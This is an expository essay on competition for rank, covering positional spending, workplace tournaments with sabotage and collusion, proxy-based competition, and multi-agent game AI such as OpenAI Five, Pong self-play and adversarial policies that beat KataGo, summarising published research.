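When status depends on rank, identical people can't all settle on spending the same amount, because any one of them could outrank the rest by spending slightly more. In equilibrium, their spending is spread between 1 and 2. Someone who spends 2 outranks everyone but ends with 0.5, the same as someone who spends 1 and outranks nobody. The cost of competing uses up the whole value of the status, so both end with what they would have had if nobody cared about rank.

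### If leisure is positional too

Frank's second step is the most open to criticism. Working longer may let a person consume more relative to others, but it reduces leisure, and people may compare their leisure too. If they care about both comparisons equally, the two effects could cancel out.

To see how, let c be the share of waking time a person works, and suppose that consumption is proportional to it. Let the reward be

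ln c − β ln c̄ + ln(1 − c) − γ ln(1 − c̄),

where ln is the natural logarithm, c̄ is what everyone else chooses, and γ is the weight on others' leisure. Each person works half the time, whatever the weights. The best common choice is

c = (1 − β)/(2 − β − γ).

If β = 0.5 and γ = 0, everyone would be better off working a third of the time. If γ is also 0.5, the best common choice is to work half the time, which is what people choose anyway. They still mind what others have, but agreeing to work less would not help them. At γ = 0.25, they should work 40% of the time, so the distortion is smaller when β and γ are closer together.

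Arrow and Dasgupta (2009), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure*, make a related objection about time. Someone who consumes more today improves their relative consumption now, but has less to spend later, when they will compare less well. Arrow and Dasgupta work out which reward functions make the two effects cancel exactly. People with such rewards would care about relative consumption without being in a rat race.

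Their argument concerns how much people consume and when, but people also choose what to consume. *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption* extends the model to include goods that others can't see. If the amount of work is fixed, people buy too much of the visible goods and too little of the hidden ones. If people can choose how much to work and others can see their leisure, the only distortion that always remains is too little spending on hidden goods. So when people also compare leisure, there may be no case for making everyone work less, but there is still a case for shifting spending from visible goods such as cars to hidden ones such as insurance.

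This also affects which tax would help. *Leapfrogging over the Joneses* (2020) describes two proposals by Frank and other economists. A progressive consumption tax would penalise high consumption but not high savings, and a luxury tax would fall on goods that confer status. A luxury tax can shift spending towards less visible goods even if people work and save the right amount. A general consumption tax discourages spending on both kinds of goods, so it is better suited to a society where people consume too much overall.

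### Do people compare some goods more than others?

The reply to the claim that comparisons cancel relies mostly on surveys. In the best-known one, published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one world, the respondent had more than other people, and in the other, the respondent had more than in the first world but less than other people. About half preferred the higher relative income even though it meant half the real income. Concern about position was strongest for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and weakest for vacation time.

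People's choices also depended on how large the incomes were. In one of their questionnaires, 33% chose to earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, rather than $100,000 while others earned $200,000. When all four amounts were four times as large, 48% chose the smaller income. If people's reward were their income minus β times other people's, anyone with β above 2/7 would choose the smaller income in both questions. The difference suggests that β varies with income, or that extra money matters less to people who already have plenty.

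The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes two later studies with similar results. Using a random sample in Sweden, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found that income and cars were highly positional on average, but leisure and car safety were not. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found houses and cars more positional than vacation and insurance, though position mattered considerably for those too. This corresponds to a γ between zero and β, so comparisons of leisure offset only part of the distortion.

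Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, used the same design in an online survey of 1,552 people in Germany in December 2022. For income, respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, choose €4,000 while others received €6,000, or state no preference. The relative advantage was chosen by 32.8% for income, 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

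The gap between income and leisure is only 7.5 percentage points, but two other motives probably cause the study to understate it. Behringer and colleagues found signs that people dissatisfied with their income tended to choose the larger amount, which would hide some concern about relative income. People who believed strongly in hard work were more likely to choose the world with less leisure, where they also had more of it than others.

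With a linear reward, someone chooses the €3,000 if their weight β is above 0.25, so these percentages give the share of people above that threshold but not how far above it they are. To check that the answers were related to comparison, Behringer and colleagues asked respondents how often they compared themselves with others. Those who did so more often were more likely to choose the higher relative position for every item except debt, though the link for leisure became statistically insignificant after accounting for the other motives.

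The article *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects this kind of evidence, arguing that the answers depend on survey design and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income instead. The difference between 33% and 48% supports the first point. But wording could explain why leisure repeatedly comes out as less positional than income only if its effect varied between goods in much the same way in the United States, Sweden and Germany.

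### Neighbours' earnings

In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) used interviews with 8,944 people living in couples in the United States, conducted in two waves between 1987 and 1994. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 7, and Luttmer matched the ratings to average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with roughly the same loss of happiness as a similar-sized fall in a person's own income.

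Luttmer did not assign people to neighbourhoods, so the link could have other causes. Unhappy people might move to richer areas, but he found a similar pattern when he followed the same people over time. Higher local earnings could also raise prices, but prices should affect everyone in the area, and the link was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours.

This is evidence that other people's success lowers happiness, but not that people overspend because of it. In the example with −βx̄, happiness falls as others consume more, yet nobody changes what they do. Showing overspending requires evidence about people's choices. Cole and colleagues cite a study by Neumark and Postlewaite, which found some evidence that a woman is more likely to take a job if her sister does. Hopkins cites two studies in which higher spending by the rich affected what people with lower incomes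 spent. That is hard to explain with models in which people care only about rank, because each person in those models responds to competition from below.

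## Prizes for rank: effort, sabotage, gambling and collusion

Competition for scarce places can arise without planning, but an employer can also create it deliberately by giving a bonus or a promotion to whoever produces the most. Economists call this a tournament. It can make people work hard even when the employer knows little about how much each person has done.

### Why an employer would pay for rank

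Judging which of two reports is better is often easier than judging how good either one is. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) argued that tournaments can be worthwhile when ranking workers costs less than measuring their output. Ranking also removes the effect of shocks that hit all workers equally. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of research on incentives in groups, gives another reason to use tournaments. An employer who judges performance subjectively can save money by rating everyone badly, but one who has promised a fixed prize has to give it to someone.

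Lazear and Rosen's basic model has two workers. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the one with the higher output gets the larger of two prizes. Let D be the gap between the prizes, and let g be the probability density of a tie when both work equally hard. A worker who then adds a little effort raises the chance of winning by g per unit, so each works up to the point where

cost of one more unit of effort = D × g.

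If each worker's luck is normal and independent, with standard deviation σ, then g is about 0.28/σ. Effort therefore rises with the prize gap and falls with σ. For a given gap, the loser's prize affects whether people are willing to take part, but not how hard they work.

Suppose that moving e extra parcels costs a worker the equivalent of e²/2 dollars, the winner gets $200, the loser gets nothing, and luck has a standard deviation of 10 parcels. Each worker then moves 5.6 extra parcels. Doubling the prize raises this to 11.3, while doubling the standard deviation instead lowers it to 2.8. But the formula fails when the prize is too large relative to luck. With the original prize and a standard deviation of 2.5, it gives 22.6 parcels, which would cost each worker $255 for an even chance of winning $200. Either worker would do better to move no extra parcels, so this can't be an equilibrium.

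Lazear and Rosen show that if workers don't mind risk, a well-chosen prize gap produces the same effort as the best piece rate (a fixed payment for each unit). In the example, if a parcel is worth $10 to the employer, the best effort is 10 parcels. A piece rate of $10 and a prize gap of about $354 both produce that effort.

Most workers do mind risk, and a prize can make their pay very uncertain. Green and Stokey (1982), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, show that if workers are risk-averse and no common shock affects their output, the best individual contracts are better for the employer than the best tournament, because ranking only adds the rivals' luck to the worker's own. If the common shock is large enough, the tournament is better.

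Tournaments can work in practice. Fleckinger and colleagues cite Lavy's finding that tournaments among teachers in Israel improved the teachers' effort and performance. Lavy compared tournaments with no incentives, so this doesn't show that ranking teachers works better than paying each one for a measured result.

### When a colleague's result belongs in the contract

A colleague's output can be a useful basis for someone's pay even though that person doesn't control it. Roughly, a measure belongs in an agent's contract if it adds information about the agent's effort beyond what the other measures provide. The economist Bengt Holmström derived the exact condition, which economists now call the informativeness principle, in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). A colleague's result meets the condition if the same luck affects both people. If their luck is unrelated and neither affects the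 other's work, including the colleague's result only makes pay more uncertain.

Holmström's proof assumes that an employer can set incentives by checking only whether a small change in effort would benefit the agent. In *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) drop this assumption and allow for an agent who may also be tempted by a large change, such as not working at all.

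Fleckinger and colleagues use a model with two workers to show how the principle affects pay. Suppose each has a project that succeeds with probability 0.6 if its owner works and 0.3 otherwise. Working costs the worker $30. The employer sees only which projects succeed and can't fine anyone. An individual bonus rewards a worker for succeeding, a relative bonus for succeeding when the colleague fails, and a group bonus for succeeding together. The table shows the smallest bonus that makes working worthwhile if the colleague also works, and the resulting average pay. Shared luck adds 0.1 to the probabilities that both succeed and that both fail, while opposed luck subtracts 0.1 from each.

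| Scheme | Bonus | Average pay, opposed luck | Average pay, unrelated luck | Average pay, shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $100 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Relative | $250 | $85 | $60 | $35 |
| Group | $167 | $43 | $60 | $77 |

When luck is shared, someone who works succeeds alone 14% of the time, and someone who slacks 2%. Succeeding alone is therefore strong evidence of work, and the employer wastes little money rewarding it. The two succeed together 46% of the time if both work and 28% if one slacks, so a group bonus often rewards someone who slacked.

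A tournament makes worse use of the same information. If the employer gave one prize to the better performer and broke ties with a coin toss, the prize would have to be $200, so average pay would be $100 whatever the correlation. That is more than any scheme in the table costs, because the employer pays even when both projects fail. Fleckinger and colleagues find that a tournament beats individual bonuses only if the employer is bad enough at judging absolute performance. In the example with shared luck, that means mistaking a double failure for a double success more than about 61% of the time.

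### Lowering a rival's output

Lazear and Rosen's two workers can't affect each other's output. If they could, removing a parcel from the rival's count would raise a worker's chance of winning as much as adding one to their own. If removing s parcels costs s² dollars in the $200 tournament, each worker adds 5.6 parcels and removes 2.8 of the other's, so half the extra output disappears and neither is more likely to win. If removing parcels cost the same as adding them, sabotage would cancel all the extra output, however large the prize.

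As with any relative reward, prizes for rank lead to sabotage only if agents can harm one another. A larger gap between prizes increases the return to both effort and sabotage. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with repeated tournaments in which both rose when the gap was larger. Participants did less damage when the experimenters explicitly called it "sabotage". Letting employers and workers communicate could also reduce sabotage, when they agreed on nearly equal prizes and higher output.

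Sabotage at work is often less direct than destroying what someone has made. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students, in groups of eight, prepare letters and hand-address envelopes for half an hour. Afterwards, a supervisor and the other students in the group counted each student's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. With a piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournaments, the best performer in each group also got $25. Pay depended only on the supervisor's assessment in one version of the tournament, and on the average assessment by the supervisor and the seven rivals in the other. The researchers also hired a letter carrier to provide an independent assessment.

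| Treatment | Envelopes per student | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, rivals' ratings don't affect pay | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, rivals' ratings affect pay | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The prize raised output when rivals had no influence on pay, though the increase was only marginally significant. When rivals did have influence, output fell below the piece-rate level. Students undercounted a rival's envelopes most when the rival had made more than they had. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had made none.

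This harm was deliberate, but not all of it was strategic. Students in the tournament credited rivals with about one good envelope too few even when their ratings couldn't affect anyone's pay. That shortfall was nearly half as large as when ratings did affect pay. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competition itself provokes this response.

Carpenter and colleagues attribute the fall in the number of envelopes students made to discouragement. Misreporting can't directly explain it, because misreporting doesn't destroy envelopes. Only 60% of students in the tournament with sabotage expected the others to report their output correctly, and the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared once the analysis accounted for this expectation. However, the researchers asked students about this expectation at the end of the session, so some who had done badly may have been explaining their result.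 The version published in 2010 also concludes that workers produce less because they expect sabotage.

Even without office politics, a group of eight in the tournament produced about 9.4 more good envelopes than under the piece rate and earned about $34 more. Each extra envelope therefore cost $3.67 instead of the usual $1.

Carpenter and colleagues also cite two studies from outside the laboratory. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that when football teams had a stronger incentive to win, they put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, and the number of goals didn't change. In a survey of Australian manufacturing, Drago and Garvey found that workers helped each other less where promotion incentives were stronger. Workers can withhold help without being hostile, and an employer may find this harder to detect than a miscounted box.

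### Taking risks

An agent can also improve its chance of a prize by making its output less predictable. Suppose ten agents compete for one prize. A safe method yields 10 units of output, and a risky one yields 20 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. If all ten agents use the safe method, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 0.1 chance of winning. If only one agent switches to the risky method, it wins whenever that method yields 20, so its chance of winning doubles to 0.2 while its expected output falls from 10 to 4.

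If all ten gamble, each again wins with probability 0.1. An agent that switches back to the safe method wins if the other nine all fail, which happens with probability 0.8⁹, or about 0.134. So there is no equilibrium in which everyone plays safe or everyone gambles. In the equilibrium where all agents behave alike, each gambles about 90% of the time. Expected total output is 46 instead of 100, and no agent is more likely to win than when everyone played safe.

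Gambling helps an agent here because there are few prizes and success puts the agent ahead of everyone who plays safe. With one prize and n agents, the first agent to gamble gains if the probability of success exceeds 1/n. With two agents, the same gamble would cut the gambler's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2. With five prizes for ten agents, the first to gamble would also be worse off. If the reward were the difference between an agent's output and its peers' average, gambling would lower the expected reward by 6, so agents that maximise expected reward would play safe.

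Whether the designer loses depends on what the output is for. A warehouse owner wants a high total, but someone who offers a prize for a new drug may only need the best result. In the example, the expected best output rises from 10 when everyone plays safe to about 18 in the mixed equilibrium. A prize for rank can help such a designer because it encourages gambles that an agent wouldn't choose if it were rewarded for its own average output.

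In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, students who scored in the top tenth on a questionnaire about risk-taking made about as many envelopes as the others, but of lower quality. The students already had these attitudes before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that a prize makes people take more risks.

### Agreeing to slack

In the $200 tournament, both workers gain if both do less. Each expects $100 from the prize and spends $16 worth of effort trying to win it, leaving $84. If both stop making the extra effort, each still wins half the time and keeps the full $100 on average. The employer still pays $200 but gets 11.3 fewer parcels.

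Such an agreement is fragile if the workers meet only once. Someone who secretly moved about 5.3 extra parcels while the other slacked would expect $115. If they meet repeatedly, see each other's effort and punish cheating by competing from then on, the agreement holds as long as each values the next round at least about half as much as the present one. It is harder to keep with more workers, since any one of them can break it.

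Two workers who can't see each other's effort may still agree to split the prize equally whoever wins, which leaves neither with a reason to make the extra effort. Fleckinger and colleagues note that the employer can't benefit from such side deals, because they restrict which pay schemes will work.

The best-known evidence comes from fruit pickers on a British farm. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) used personnel records to compare their productivity under a piece rate and under a relative scheme, in which a picker who worked faster lowered the pay of the others in the field. The relative scheme based pay on the ratio of a picker's productivity to the average, not on rank, but it gave the pickers the same reason to hold back together. The average picker was at least 50% more productive under the piece rate, so the farm got at least a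 third less fruit from the same hours under the relative scheme.

Bandiera and colleagues attribute the difference to pickers taking some account of how their effort harmed others, especially when they worked beside friends. The pickers held back, which is the opposite of what the envelope stuffers did. But they held back only when they could see one another, and people who just wanted their friends to earn more would have done so even when unobserved. An unspoken agreement, in which each picker can notice who breaks it, fits the evidence better than kindness alone.

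### Choosing weak rivals

An agent that can influence whom it competes with can win more often without producing more. Suppose one worker in the $200 tournament has a rival who is 20 parcels less able. The stronger worker wins 92% of the time and expects $182 after the cost of effort, compared with $84 against an equal. Each worker's extra effort falls from 5.6 parcels to 2.1, because a little more work is unlikely to change who wins.

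When a prize doesn't depend on the quality of the opposition, contestants benefit from weaker rivals, which is a problem if they influence who takes part. An employee on a hiring panel may prefer a mediocre candidate to a stronger one who would compete with them for promotion. The employer then gets a weaker hire and less effort from both employees. A reward for absolute performance doesn't create this motive, and pay for the group's results gives the panel member a reason to hire the best candidate.

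Fleckinger and colleagues report Brown's finding that less talented golfers performed worse in tournaments when a highly skilled player took part. This supports the prediction that lopsided contests reduce effort, at least among those likely to lose. The golfers didn't choose their opponents, so the finding isn't evidence that people choose weak rivals.

### Competing on an imperfect measure

Even without sabotage or collusion, an agent can reach the top of a ranking by improving something the designer doesn't want. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) simulates this with an earlier version of the scientists-and-publications model that led to lock-in.

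Braganza represents each competitor's way of working, or practice, as a direction on a plane. One direction serves only the proxy and another serves the goal. The cosine of the angle between them is how much a unit of effort devoted entirely to the proxy advances the goal. At 60 degrees this is 0.5, so even a competitor who works only for the proxy does some good. At 90 degrees it is zero, and at 120 degrees it is −0.5, so working harder for the proxy harms the goal.

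The strength of competition is the share of competitors who count as losers. If it is 0.9, only the top tenth are safe. In each round, competitors first adjust their effort based on their rank, their talent and how much they care about the goal. Newcomers then replace some of the losers and copy the winners' practices with small random changes. Practices that serve the proxy can therefore spread even if no individual decides to change how they work.

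Braganza finds that the population settles at a fairly stable level of what he calls corruption, meaning practices aimed at the proxy instead of the goal. That level depends on how much information the proxy carries about the goal and how strongly competitors care about the goal. Tougher competition mainly affects the pressure towards that level. Effort is highest when competition is moderate.

These findings suggest that increasing the share of losers is a poor response to a bad measure, since beyond some point it also reduces effort. But the model assumes several of the forces it is used to study, including a moral motive and a strong desire to stay in the profession. Its results show that these forces are enough to produce the pattern, but don't measure how strong they are in any real field.

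### When group pay does better

Group pay removes the motive to harm colleagues, because each member gains when the others succeed. Fleckinger and colleagues find that it is also the cheapest way to induce effort when one person's work makes another's success more likely, provided that one person's luck is unrelated to the other's. For example, if two retailers sell complementary products, one retailer's promotion brings customers to both. Relative pay is cheaper when one person's effort reduces the other's chance of success.

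That result assumes that the employer wants everyone to work hard, which isn't always so. Suppose two retailers sell a manufacturer's product, and each has a good month with probability 0.5 if both promote it or if neither does. If only one promotes it, that retailer's probability is 0.7 and the other's is 0.3. Promotion only moves customers from one retailer to the other, so total sales are no higher when both promote than when neither does. If promoting costs each retailer $30, the manufacturer can induce this worthless effort most cheaply with relative pay, at about $47 per retailer, compared with $75 for individual bonuses and $188 for a group bonus.

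Under group pay, each member may leave the work to the others. In the two-project example, the group bonus of $167 makes working worthwhile only if the colleague works too. If the colleague slacks, working raises the chance of a joint success by only 9 percentage points. That is worth $15, half of what the work costs, so it is also an equilibrium for both to slack. The relative bonus of $250 avoids this problem because working pays well even when the colleague slacks.

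A group bonus that rewards only joint success needs less measurement, because the employer doesn't have to know which project failed. But the employer may still need to monitor individuals to rule out the equilibrium in which both agents slack.

The comparison changes again if workers can see each other's effort and expect to work together for a long time. Under shared luck, relative pay looked cheapest at $35. But under that scheme, each worker has $5 left after the cost of effort if both work, and gets $27.50 if both slack. If they can keep an agreement to slack, they will. Under group pay, seeing each other's effort helps the employer, because each worker can threaten to stop working if the other does. If they care almost as much about the future as the present, a group bonus of about $111 is enough to sustain effort. Average pay is then $51, less than the $60 that individual bonuses cost.

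Workers' preferences also affect which scheme is cheaper. People who like being ahead respond more strongly to relative pay, and people who dislike inequality respond better to group pay. Changing the scheme can affect members of the same team differently. Fleckinger and colleagues cite Hansen's study of service representatives at financial institutions, in which the less productive representatives improved and the more productive ones got worse when team rewards replaced individual pay.

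## Game-playing agents trained to beat each other

Someone who builds a game-playing program wants it to win, and it can win only if its opponent loses. A relative reward fits that goal, whereas an employer usually wants every worker to do well. Progress is harder to measure, because designers often judge these programs by how often they beat one another.

The reward and the measure of progress can fail separately. Rewarding an agent for lowering its opponent's score is a fault only if the designer wants that score to be high. But even with the right reward, the designer cannot tell from win rates whether training is working, because the average win rate among agents that learn together is one half whether they are all improving, standing still or getting worse.

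### How OpenAI Five's reward became zero-sum

In April 2019, a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, or heroes, try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the AI company OpenAI trained it. Copies of one neural network controlled all five heroes on a team and learned from rewards by trial and error. The program trained through self-play, facing its current version in 80% of games and an older version in the rest.

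OpenAI wanted its agents to beat professional players. But each game involved about 20,000 decisions, so OpenAI, like the designers of the capture-the-flag agents, added rewards for events along the way. Each hero on the winning team earned 5 points. A hero also earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold it collected and lost 1 point when it died, and the whole team earned points for destroying enemy buildings.

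OpenAI then subtracted the average of the enemies' rewards from each hero's reward. Berner and colleagues give the reason that only one team can win, so anything that benefits one team hurts the other. A separate parameter, which they call team spirit and write as τ, set how far teammates shared their rewards. Together, the two steps give hero i the reward

Rᵢ = (1 − τ)pᵢ + τP − E,

where pᵢ is what the hero earned from events, P is its own team's average and E is the enemy team's average. The ten heroes' rewards always add up to zero. Without the subtraction, two teams that left each other alone and gathered gold could both earn high rewards, although only one of them could win.

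Suppose a hero collects 1,000 units of gold at the start of a game, worth 6 points. At τ = 0 it keeps all 6, and at τ = 1 each of the team's five heroes gets 1.2. If the hero instead stops an enemy from collecting 1,000 units, E falls by 1.2 and every hero on the team gains 1.2, whatever τ is. The hero therefore prefers collecting gold to denying it at τ = 0 and values the two equally at τ = 1. Both actions are always worth 6 points to the team as a whole, so the comparison weight between teams is 1 at every τ.

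OpenAI ultimately wanted the heroes to act for the whole team, which corresponds to τ = 1. It started τ at 0.3 and raised it during training, because less sharing gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions while it learned the basics.

Subtracting the enemies' rewards can't correct a badly chosen reward for events, since a team can lead in gold and still lose. OpenAI chose these rewards using its staff's knowledge of the game. It subtracted 0.6 points from a hero's reward for killing an enemy, because the gold and experience from a kill already added so much reward. In a smaller experiment, agents whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned much more slowly but still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently.

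OpenAI also let the public play against the finished program for four days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 human teams beat it at least once. Many teams abandoned games, which OpenAI counted as wins for the program. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

### Pong, from competition to cooperation

Changing the comparison weight in a single game shows how much behaviour depends on it. In the 2015 version of *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a program playing Pong always lost a point when it missed the ball, and the researchers varied its reward for an opponent's miss from +1 to −1. If a program's result is minus the number of balls it misses, this reward is the comparison weight α. At α = 1 the game is the usual zero-sum one, at α = 0 the reward is absolute, and at α = −1 both programs lose a point whenever either one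 misses.

The table gives averages for some of the settings after training. Serving time is the number of frames before a new ball comes into play.

| α | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Serving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

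At α = 1, the programs served quickly and often bounced the ball off the walls, which makes it harder to return. At α = −1, they passed it straight across the screen and sometimes kept it in play indefinitely. When α was zero or less, they avoided serving, because they could only lose points by playing a new ball. Play then restarted only when one of the programs served by a random action, which took about 400 frames on average.

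Making the reward absolute did not make the programs cooperate. Rallies were shortest at α = 0, where a program gains nothing from scoring but ends the rally and so avoids the risk of missing the ball itself. Even at α = −0.5, where both would do best to keep the ball in play forever, a rally lasted only about six hits. The 2017 version of *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this is because long rallies require skill from both programs, and a program that is likely to miss soon does better to score and lose 0.5 than to miss and lose 1.

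Results at the two most cooperative settings varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 500 hits. The averages also come from ten games played after training, so they don't show how much the outcome would change if the researchers retrained the programs.

A designer who wants a strong Pong player would choose α = 1, and one who wants long rallies would choose α = −1.

### Winning more while getting worse

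In coevolution, each program's success depends on how it does against other programs that are also evolving. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) distinguishes a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. Noble's lecture slides on these experiments, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, call these subjective and objective fitness. The games are simple enough that objective fitness is obvious. In the basic version, each player is a number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins.

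If every player's skill rises from 10 to 90 at the same pace, each still wins half its games, just as it would if they all stayed at 50, so win rates don't show whether the players are improving. *Intransitivity revisited coevolutionary dynamics of numbers games* (2005) traces this problem to the lack of any global measure of fitness. Coevolution can then fail through cycling or through the Red Queen effect, in which players keep changing without gaining on one another.

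Players can even get worse through a series of victories. In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each player has several numbers, and the contest depends only on the number where the two players are closest. The table shows three players with two numbers each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and a player's objective fitness is the sum of its two numbers.

| Player | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average score | Objective fitness |
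|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 5) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| B = (9, 3) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| C = (8, 8) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

B beats C because their first numbers are only 1 apart and B's is higher, so C's large lead on the second number doesn't count. A beats B and C beats A, both on the second number. All three have the same average score, although C's objective fitness is almost twice A's.

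If a population consists entirely of Cs, a B wins all its games and its descendants take over. A can then displace B. These two takeovers lower objective fitness from 16 to 9. If C then returns, the population has completed a cycle, and Watson and Pollack say that it "chases its own tail". Objective fitness may instead keep falling, because (5, 0) beats A, and (0, 1) beats (5, 0). Noble reports that objective fitness did fall in a simulation of this kind, and that random drift was not the cause.

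If 10 is the highest number allowed, a player with two tens can never lose. The game therefore rewards the best possible player, but selecting players by how they do against current opponents may lead away from that player.

Under a different rule, the number on which two players differ most decides the contest. Each player has ten numbers, and the objective is to be high on all of them, but players raise only a few at a time and no good all-round player evolves.

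### When one side always wins

A comparison gives no useful signal if its result never changes. Suppose one population's numbers lie between 60 and 70 and its opponents' between 20 and 30. An opponent with 30 loses every game, just like one with 20, so selection no longer favours the higher number. Noble calls this disengagement. In the basic number game, two populations of 25 both reached the maximum when each player met 15 opponents, but they periodically disengaged when each met only one. Workers also make less effort in lopsided tournaments, for a similar reason.

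Noble also describes simulations by Cartlidge in which disengagement became less of a problem when defeating every opponent no longer earned a player the highest reward.

OpenAI needed a measure of its program's progress other than the self-play win rate, so Berner and colleagues rated each new version by its games against 83 reference programs with fixed ratings. The ratings ran from 0 for random play to 254 for the version that beat the world champions. OpenAI tried to avoid matches between programs more than 10 points apart, which the stronger one would win over 85% of the time, because closer games give more information.

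This measure was not fully independent of the training. Most of the reference programs were earlier versions of OpenAI Five. Updates to Dota 2 also inflated the ratings of newer agents, because they had trained on the version of the game used for testing.

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a more general circularity. The difficulty of a test against opponents depends on how intelligent the opponents are, so a tester has to measure their intelligence first. Choosing opponents at random would allow a comparison between two agents but would not provide a universal scale.

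Results against one opponent can be misleading. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares a Pong program trained only against the game's built-in opponent with one trained against another learning program. The first learned to exploit an apparent weakness in the built-in opponent. It lost to the second by an average of 21 to 2, and also lost to all four versions of a hand-written opponent. The second beat three of those versions and lost to the strongest by only 1.3 points on average. Self-play can therefore produce more general skill than training against one fixed program, at least in a game as simple as Pong.

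### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

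Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries, programs whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. An adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see the network's internal settings. Because an untrained adversary would almost always lose and have little to learn from, Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

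One adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, the adversary's scattered stones stopped KataGo's largest area from counting as territory. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

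They then trained an adversary against this defended version, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo without the passing defence lost 97.3% of its games to this adversary. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour, it still lost 72% of 50 games. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

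The adversary is not a good Go player, since human amateurs beat it. But it beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs, so the three form the same kind of cycle as in the three-player table. KataGo's strong play against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness.

Exploitability measures the most that any opponent could gain against a program above what perfect play by both sides would give. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and perfect play 0, an opponent that wins 97.3% of games averages 0.946. KataGo's exploitability at that level of search was therefore at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

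People can use the ring attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, without help from a computer. Other players have used it to beat several Go programs other than KataGo.

The weakness matters a great deal to a designer who wants a program that no opponent can reliably beat, though it may make little difference to people who use KataGo to practise or analyse games.

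### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. But after more training against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo then trained against it, over repeated rounds. The other was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

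| Defence | Results against known attacks | Results against later attacks |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, up to December 2023 | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% of games at 512 visits to a new type of attack, and 65% at 4,096 visits to a changed ring attack |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Learned to win over 95% of games against the previous round's adversary | Lost 81% at 512 visits to a separately trained adversary, and 42% at 65,536 visits to the last round's adversary |
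| Vision transformer | No training against attacks | Also lost to ring attacks |

The type of attack that won 91% of games, which did not use rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's developers added examples of the new attacks to its training in February 2024, but the May 2024 network still lost 56% of games to another ring attack, even with 65,536 visits.

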